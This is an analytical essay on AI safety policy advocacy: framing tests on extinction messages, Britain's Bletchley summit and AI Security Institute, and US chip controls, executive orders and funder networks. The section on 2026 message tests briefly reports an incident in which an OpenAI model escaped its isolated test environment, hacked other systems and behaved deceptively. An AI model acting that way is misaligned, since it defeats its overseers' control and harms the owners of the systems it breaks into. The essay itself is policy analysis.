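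The explanation is plausible, but these cases do not show a steady decline. Colorado went from a party-line vote in 2021 to a bipartisan one in 2022, the reverse of what happened in Illinois. The cases also end in 2022, so they are only suggestive evidence of why later bills divided the parties. And because Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, they could not examine failed attempts at subsystem shopping. Idaho does show that a friendlier description can come with a weaker bill, since the sponsors won unanimous support for a bill that no longer required anyone to deal with bias.

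### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Many people who work on AI safety fear that advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and some have said so in prominent open letters. They disagree about whether it is wise to lead with this risk when addressing the public, and this is the sharpest dispute about framing.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warning the public about AI catastrophe is a mistaken tactic, although they accept that the danger is real. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk. They point to three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress hard to believe, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. In their view, three years of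 warnings have produced no mass movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs scored highest, and children also scored highly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

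This method ranks messages well, but one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. It also records what people say would make them act, which may differ from what actually does. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one can pull down the average. This happened with mental health, which would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale, without a line about AI as a therapist.

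The Seismic Foundation's survey, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Of the respondents, 60% worried about AI's effect on human relationships, 57% worried about its effect on jobs, and only 31% felt confident AI would benefit humanity. But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems.

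Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60% in various polls. Campaigners, however, have quoted Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two accounts conflict, possibly because the questions were worded differently, so neither is a safe basis for saying that extinction warnings have backfired. A steady 60% would mean that the warnings have not increased concern, but also that a majority is already concerned.

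Another objection to extinction warnings is that they distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

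These results are compatible with those of Trippenbach and colleagues, because a message can make people more worried without making them more likely to act. They also leave part of the distraction argument untested. Reading a headline about extinction does not reduce a person's capacity to worry about discrimination, but discussion of extinction may still crowd out other harms where legislatures have limited session time and editors have limited space.

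The psychological barriers would make it hard to build a mass movement around extinction, but an advocate who wants to persuade 50 legislators does not need one. More than 100 British parliamentarians have publicly backed AI safety measures after ControlAI, a small campaign group that talks openly about extinction, approached them. This does not prove that the extinction message persuaded them, since personal meetings might have worked with another message, but it does show that a message that ranks last with the public need not be a handicap with politicians.

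### Tests in 2026

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned experiments in Britain and the United States, with eight conditions each, in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its British trial, from March 2026, had 3,467 participants and measured how willing they were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

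Extinction also scored low in the American test. The rest of the ranking differs, partly because the American test did not include the environment as a theme. Jobs may have come first in the United States only because the test had no message about data centres' use of water and power. The British results also show that concern about an issue is a poor guide to willingness to act on it. In Seismic's survey, damage to relationships was a slightly more common concern than jobs but scored well below jobs on willingness to act.

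More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, so it does not show which harm persuaded them. Signing a petition during a survey also takes little effort, and it is unclear how many signers would have written to a politician or attended a meeting.

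Another set of tests suggests that the extinction frame does badly partly because it lacks examples. Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model got out of its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible after hearing this account, and many were horrified.

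This result fits the argument of Trippenbach and colleagues better than it might seem. They had to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* turned people against nuclear weapons, even though nuclear war is also a threat of mass death. They answered that viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the Second World War. On that view, people can engage with a catastrophic risk once they have seen something like it happen, and the Hugging Face incident may have begun to provide such an example for AI.

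However, Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. It added an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. These changes could have contributed to the improvement. Focus groups are also small and do not represent voters as a whole.

Most participants had not heard of the incident before the session, so it reached the public too slowly to be a focusing event in Birkland's strict sense. It affected their views only when somebody told them about it and explained why it mattered, so policy entrepreneurs still have much to do to publicize and explain even a striking event.

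Support for rules depended much less on how the risk was described. In the first round, participants backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis, and freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did not act. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as a general idea but were more receptive to particular rules. Liberals liked the rules too, though some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. Advocates may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support a reporting requirement.

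Support is easier to win in a focus group than in a real campaign. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits for health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of its claims. But companies that oppose a bill can choose better arguments. Some of the conservative men had already thought of one, that rules in the United States would not restrain China. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, which a state legislator cannot offer.

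## The 2023 extinction warnings, the Bletchley summit and the UK's AI institute

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the same declaration on the dangers of advanced AI at a summit that Britain had announced five months earlier. Two open letters about those dangers had appeared that spring, so the summit is a test of whether public warnings can influence a government.

British governments had previously paid little attention to extreme risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces a light-touch policy through several prime ministers. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself.

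### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had much the same effect as a focusing event because it made people doubt that existing policy was enough, although, like AlphaGo's victory, it had no victims.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. The British government kept to its light-touch approach in a white paper the same month, which mentioned existential risk only briefly. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT), largely to build British capability in them.

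On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

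Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were in "a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). He also put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had written an essay for the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In late October Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The delegates met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War.

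### What the warnings caused

In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Tools and Weapons, Sunak traced the summit to the Downing Street meeting. He recalled the three company heads telling him that the speed of progress had surprised them and that the risks would arrive during his time in office. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders needed their own forum on AI. If he remembers correctly, he decided this before the extinction statement appeared. The private and public warnings were hardly independent, since some of the same people gave both.

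His account calls for some caution because he gave it three years later, to the president of Microsoft, and he now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. It also suits everyone in that conversation, since it shows company heads acting out of public spirit and a prime minister listening to them. However, it is consistent with the dates of the events.

The extinction statement's clearest effect was on language. Sunak quoted it in October 2023, in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, and described losing control to a superintelligence as an unlikely but extreme possibility. A week earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration refers to catastrophic harm but not to extinction.

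Some of what followed was already under way. The Lords committee that dismissed superintelligence in 2018 had also proposed a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, though on ethics. The taskforce had its funding before the extinction statement was published. But between April and June the taskforce's purpose moved from building models towards examining their dangers. The choice of Hogarth to lead it is better evidence of the advocates' influence than the summit is.

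The letters also can't explain why Britain acted and others didn't, because every government could read them. Britain had Google DeepMind in London, a prime minister who had worked in California, and a wish to find a role outside the European Union. The warnings probably made a summit easier to justify to other leaders and sceptical officials, but the company heads' access to Sunak and his own enthusiasm seem to have mattered more.

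### Clifford's diplomacy

Sunak recalls that his officials were nervous about organising a global summit on an untried subject in about six months. Much of the work fell to Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of a government research agency. By his own account, Clifford led the design of the taskforce, then took leave from his company to run preparations and negotiations for the summit as the prime minister's representative. He told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until 2023, none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. Clifford knew the heads of those companies personally, which made him useful to both sides.

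The hardest decision was whether to invite China. Sunak says leaving China out would have been easiest, given Western disputes with Beijing over the telecoms company Huawei and supply chains. He argued to President Biden and his advisers that any eventual rules would have to cover China, the other country building the technology. China attended part of the summit, and a smaller group of like-minded countries held separate sessions without it.

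Clifford risked time and reputation and assembled a coalition, so he fits the definition of a policy entrepreneur well. Sunak, like London's mayor with the congestion charge, was both advocate and decision maker. That helps explain the speed but also left the policy dependent on one politician, who lost office in July 2024.

Twenty-eight governments signed the declaration. Companies also agreed to let government institutes test their models before release. According to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), some British officials had hoped other countries would back the British taskforce as the tester of new models for everyone. But the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used the summit to announce an American institute. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, indicated that there would be no AI bill because the government first had to understand the problem.

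Whether the summit succeeded depends on the standard used. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* and the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* both judged it a success as a diplomatic event, apart from Sunak's odd public interview with Elon Musk. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals from advocates published the month before, had graded the possible results. An "adequate" summit would acknowledge extinction risk, agree in principle to limit the further scaling of AI, and require developers to prove very advanced systems safe before building them. Bletchley met none of these conditions in full, although its signatories came close to acknowledging extinction risk.

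### Why other countries copied the institute

The institute's first stated mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. Its staff, mostly technical experts, test the most capable models for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They also look for ways round the models' safeguards and advise ministers on what they find. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

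Other governments could adopt this design without much opposition because it commits them to learning about AI before deciding whether to regulate it. Ministers who want growth can accept that as easily as ministers who fear catastrophe. Sunak argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that a public body could draw on the secret knowledge of the security services. Several countries founded their own institutes. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies also promised to publish safety policies, governments agreed to link the institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. In Mintrom's terms this was scaling up, though the first copy, the American institute, also ended the hope that a single British institute would do the testing.

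The design's light demands on companies also drew criticism. In February 2024, the Society for Computers & Law reported, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee also warned of a growing risk of regulatory capture, in which a few large firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Bletchley gives that worry some support, because the companies asked the government to take the risks seriously and got voluntary testing with no new legal duties.

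### From safety to security

The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Sunak attributes this to the new US administration, which he says saw any concern with safety as being against growth. The same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised national security and crime.

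The British institute's work continued largely unchanged after the change in framing. But its American counterpart has had its name and mission changed and now receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Britain has still not passed binding rules for the developers of frontier models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised them for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, and its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had said a statutory code would make companies share their test results. Labour won the election but did not introduce a bill. In the King's Speech of May 2026, the government listed 37 bills for the parliamentary session. According to Osborne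 Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), the speech contained no plans for further AI regulation, though one bill would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Without a law, the institute could only ask companies for access to their models. The consequences became clear in September 2026, when the institute disclosed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Testing of the latest models resumed in October, after talks between the two governments. Even a British statute might not have overcome an American objection.

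### Whether advocates asked for too much

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued before the Paris summit that advocates had misused their opportunity. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) wrote that the policy window ChatGPT opened was too small for their ambitions. In December 2024 he could point to a vetoed bill in California, an American executive order that the next president was likely to revoke, and a European law whose reach he doubted.

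He argues, in part, that because advocates wanted rules against dangers that had not yet appeared, the costs (paperwork, reporting duties, a feeling of yet more regulation) came immediately, while the benefits would come later. Advocates also had to describe frightening scenarios to justify the rules. They usually hedged, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came away thinking that AI-assisted bioterrorism was imminent, and the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models added little to the risk.

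In Europe, alliances left advocates who mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models defending an entire law full of other groups' demands. In California, their push gave opponents a reason to organise, and Leicht expected those opponents to return faster next time. He thought the institutes were the real success, because founding a body provokes less resistance than imposing a duty, and officials who have built credibility can use it when the next policy window opens. In his view, advocates should have devoted more of the first window to funding and protecting the institutes.

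Leicht admits that his case depends on how AI develops. If the danger grows gradually, with warning signs, waiting makes sense. If it arrives suddenly, or if 2023 was the only chance, advocates should have pushed harder.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, starts from the position Leicht's advocates were left in and recommends working on three things at once. Advocates can try to raise interest with better arguments. They can also take the level of interest as given and find measures that serve a government's other aims, such as better crisis planning or the ability to monitor what AI can do, provided the overlap is genuine. Finally, they can draft rules that are politically impossible now and keep them ready for an incident.

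gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, supports that last recommendation with American precedents. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the crash. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. In these cases, as the essay acknowledges, the prepared text came through relationships inside government. The essay also looks only at crises that produced laws.

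### The later statements

Advocates kept using open letters to raise interest. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". This went well beyond the six-month pause proposed in 2023. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the total later passed 50,000. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the one-sentence extinction warning in 2023, were not among the initial signatories.

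No government adopted the ban. In Britain, the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that the minister who replied, Baroness Lloyd, began with the technology's potential for science, public services and growth. Later that year the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and commit Britain to leading an international coalition for a worldwide ban. Its aim closely matches the statement's, but ControlAI had been lobbying British parliamentarians separately, so the statement's organisers can claim at most part of the credit. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged that this one, which lacked government backing, was unlikely to get far.

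The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was an attempt to build a coalition. The Future of Life Institute gathered the people who wrote it in New Orleans in January, and Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations among its backers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had 908 named signatories and 313 organisations by July. It begins with machines replacing people as workers, carers and companions, which is closer than extinction to the themes that scored well in the message tests. The organisations matter more than the famous signatories because they have members and staff who can keep working after the press coverage ends.

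It is hard to connect any policy to the declaration so far. The organisers published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI, but respondents chose between opposing statements, so the result is weak evidence of how much they cared. Bannon and Rice signed both documents and agree on little else. If Sabatier is right about coalitions of convenience, this one will have trouble once it has to choose between specific bills.

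In a third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. In September, Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports.

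The shared phrase suggests that the employees influenced how their bosses described the problem, but it does not show that they caused the change of position. Between the two statements, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei cited the attack and AI's growing ability to improve itself, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. World leaders took up the theme at the United Nations later that month. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but wanted practical solutions. Trump, whose government the employees had addressed, wrote that the only guardrail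 AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The number of signatures seems to have made little difference to how these statements were received. In May 2023 a prime minister quoted a statement with a few hundred signatures, while 50,000 signatures on another did not produce a ban. Politicians and companies responded most visibly when the people warning them also built the technology. But those people also asked for less, and a government can more easily agree to recognise a risk or develop some tools than to prohibit a product.

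### The window of 2026

By autumn 2026 the British government was interested in AI safety again. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, had treated AI as peripheral, according to press comment collected in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In November a cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The AI Security Institute also told Burnham that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. He asked the institute to publish its letter, in which officials wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November he set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on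 AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

This is close to what Leicht predicted. There was warning of the danger, a new policy window opened, and a prime minister relied on a government institute whose credibility had survived two changes of leader. The contrast with the American institute also fits his view, since he had warned that its link to a contested executive order made it vulnerable. But the attack on the ministry happened at almost the same time as the letter, so nobody can tell whether Burnham would have acted on either alone.

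Leicht's worry about lost credibility looks weaker now. Coxon's warnings in September were as stark as anything from 2023, and American lawmakers from both parties responded to them. Leicht also underestimated what early pushes for legislation could achieve, since California enacted a narrower law less than a year after he wrote. Britain followed something like his preferred course, building an institution and postponing regulation. When the new policy window opened, it had respected experts with no statutory powers.

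Whittlestone foresaw that an AI incident could revive interest, and much of what Britain then did fits her advice to find measures that serve other aims. The government chose to add new AI provisions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and put £500 million towards cyber defences, the protection of public services and the testing of frontier AI. Using an existing bill is fast, but it limits what the provisions can do, because this bill regulates essential services and their suppliers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the bill's incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an AI attack and not to the companies that built the system.

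There were also stricter proposals. In 2025 Ritchie and colleagues recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model or power to halt its deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training. The committee's proposal resembles the 2025 one, but many people had suggested a regulator by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Ritchie and colleagues influenced the committee.

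The British government had no bill ready to introduce. The committee asked for one in the next parliamentary session, which is not expected to begin before late 2027. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester that November, and Burnham has already conceded that the world cannot wait that long.

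## Advisers, fellows and funders behind US executive action on AI

American presidents have made most federal policy on advanced AI without new laws. They use executive orders, which tell government agencies what to do, and export regulations, which the Commerce Department writes under existing powers. A small group of officials drafts these texts, often in secret, so a policy entrepreneur who holds a government post, or has friends who do, may not need a public campaign. Such people did much to shape the chip export controls of October 2022 and the executive order on AI of October 2023.

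### The chip controls

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and China has struggled to make its own. A government that controls the supply of these chips, and of the machines that make them, can therefore slow another country's progress in AI.

The first Trump administration had already started to use this power. In 2019 it stopped the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence, but suppliers got round the restriction by shipping goods from outside the United States. In 2020 it invoked the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made anywhere in the world with American technology or know-how.

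Those measures targeted particular companies. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the broader policy to two institutions. One was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, which Jason Matheny ran. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports there in which they urged tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The other was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress. Chris McGuire led its research, and it recommended export controls in 2021.

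All five joined the Biden administration in 2021. Matheny oversaw technology policy from a post shared between the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office, and Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate, where McGuire also worked. According to a history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the team assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later.

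They had a plan ready by late 2021, but the administration argued over it for most of the next year. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought cutting it off would push it to build its own chip industry. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted stricter limits, and Biden sided with them.

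House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". The plan was already months old, so the exercises explain its timing better than its content. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to go into full production.

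The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted exports to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them. Officials would refuse licences by default. The rule also applied the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling China the same chips. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. With this rule, it sought as large a lead as possible.

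The CSET group has a better claim to credit than most policy entrepreneurs. The rule covered both things their reports had singled out. A former official at the Commerce Department, which had favoured looser limits, said Chhabra knew from his first day exactly what he wanted. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make chipmaking equipment, followed in 2023 only under American pressure, so countries were not simply adopting such controls on their own. But the incoming administration told the group to start work on equipment controls during the transition, presumably because it was already inclined to adopt them. Some tightening would probably have happened without the group. Their contribution was more likely the scope of the controls and the technical work that made them enforceable.

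### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and CSET had almost no other income. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about extreme risks from AI. The foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

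Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. The foundation, however, had paid for much of the research that made him a candidate for the job.

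Critics see a conflict of interest because Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. But CSET's researchers were making the case for controls before Moskovitz invested in early 2021, which weakens this argument. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In that case, the advisers would not have been taking instructions, but a donor's funding would still have determined which experts were available to a new administration.

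### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and hand over the results of safety tests. This requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The section also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards.

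That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4 of the order. A RAND spokesperson said its role was to provide initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress.

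The overlap between Alstott's testimony and the order is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because he testified only six weeks before Biden signed. RAND may have put the ideas into the order, or Alstott may have been recommending to Congress what RAND already knew the White House was drafting. Others were also discussing the policy. By then, senators had published a plan to license AI developers, which would have gone further than a reporting requirement.

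Cruz's letter is a hostile source. It treats the safety tests as a scheme to censor speech and lists RAND's connections as evidence of a common purpose. These include a $16 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. Sabatier's "devil shift" would predict such an account from an opponent. But Cruz and RAND's spokesperson at least agree that RAND contributed something, and RAND had reason to play down its part once the story became controversial.

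### Fellows in Congress

Two months before the RAND story, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, each had a fellow paid by the foundation. Richard Blumenthal, one of the senators behind the licensing plan, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

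Critics feared that fellows worried about distant catastrophes would draw Congress away from rules on harms that were already happening. They also thought the fellows' preferred policies would suit the largest companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few firms able to cope with it, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, The New American's partisan account of the same reporting. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, replied, according to the article, that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, was a separate organisation, and that the foundation had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

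That reply addresses direct control but not the complaint about priorities. A foundation can influence priorities by funding only fellows who are interested in AI risk, without telling them what to say.

Washington's policy record gives the complaint only limited support. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, recounts that Congress passed no AI regulation in 2023 or 2024, so rules on catastrophic risk did not take the place of rules on discrimination. The 2023 order included sections on civil rights and workers alongside section 4. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that the AI ethics movement has been unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI very commonly discuss ethics at length. None of this shows what senators would have worked on with different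 staff.

Outside money was not new either. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff of the White House science office. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

Congress also wanted more experts than it could get. Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers for NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024 through a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Wagstaff analysed bills and helped to develop one on teaching consumers about AI, a subject unrelated to extinction. With so many openings unfilled, whoever can pay for fellows can influence which kinds of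 expertise Congress has. Publicly funded fellowships would reduce that influence more than disclosure rules would.

### Dean Ball's route to the White House

Advocates of lighter rules use the same route. Dean Ball wrote a newsletter on AI policy, *Hyperdimensional*, and held posts at three organisations, including the free-market Mercatus Center. In April 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposed an alternative to a government regulator. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers who took part would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

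Ball expected competition among the private bodies to produce better methods than a single regulator would find. The plan included safeguards against bodies attracting clients by being lax. Ball also argued that rules should apply to companies rather than to individual models, because a threshold for "frontier" models soon covers ordinary ones. In the paper's acknowledgements, the author thanks people for help in finding "opportunities for policy entrepreneurship".

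Ball joined the White House and became, in The Wire China's words, "a lead writer" of Trump's AI Action Plan, which was published in July 2025. The plan sought American dominance in AI. It kept export controls, at least on paper, and proposed new ones on components for chipmaking machines. Ball left the White House in August.

Ball's influence is harder to establish than the CSET group's by the same tests. Trump had turned against Biden's approach to AI before Ball arrived, and the officials who signed the plan's introduction (David Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio) were all more senior. Ball's most distinctive idea, protection from lawsuits, needs a statute, so no White House plan could have delivered it. A person drafting a document makes many small choices about wording and emphasis that matter, but outsiders can rarely trace them.

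### How quickly the gains disappeared

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duties after less than 15 months. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and had advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

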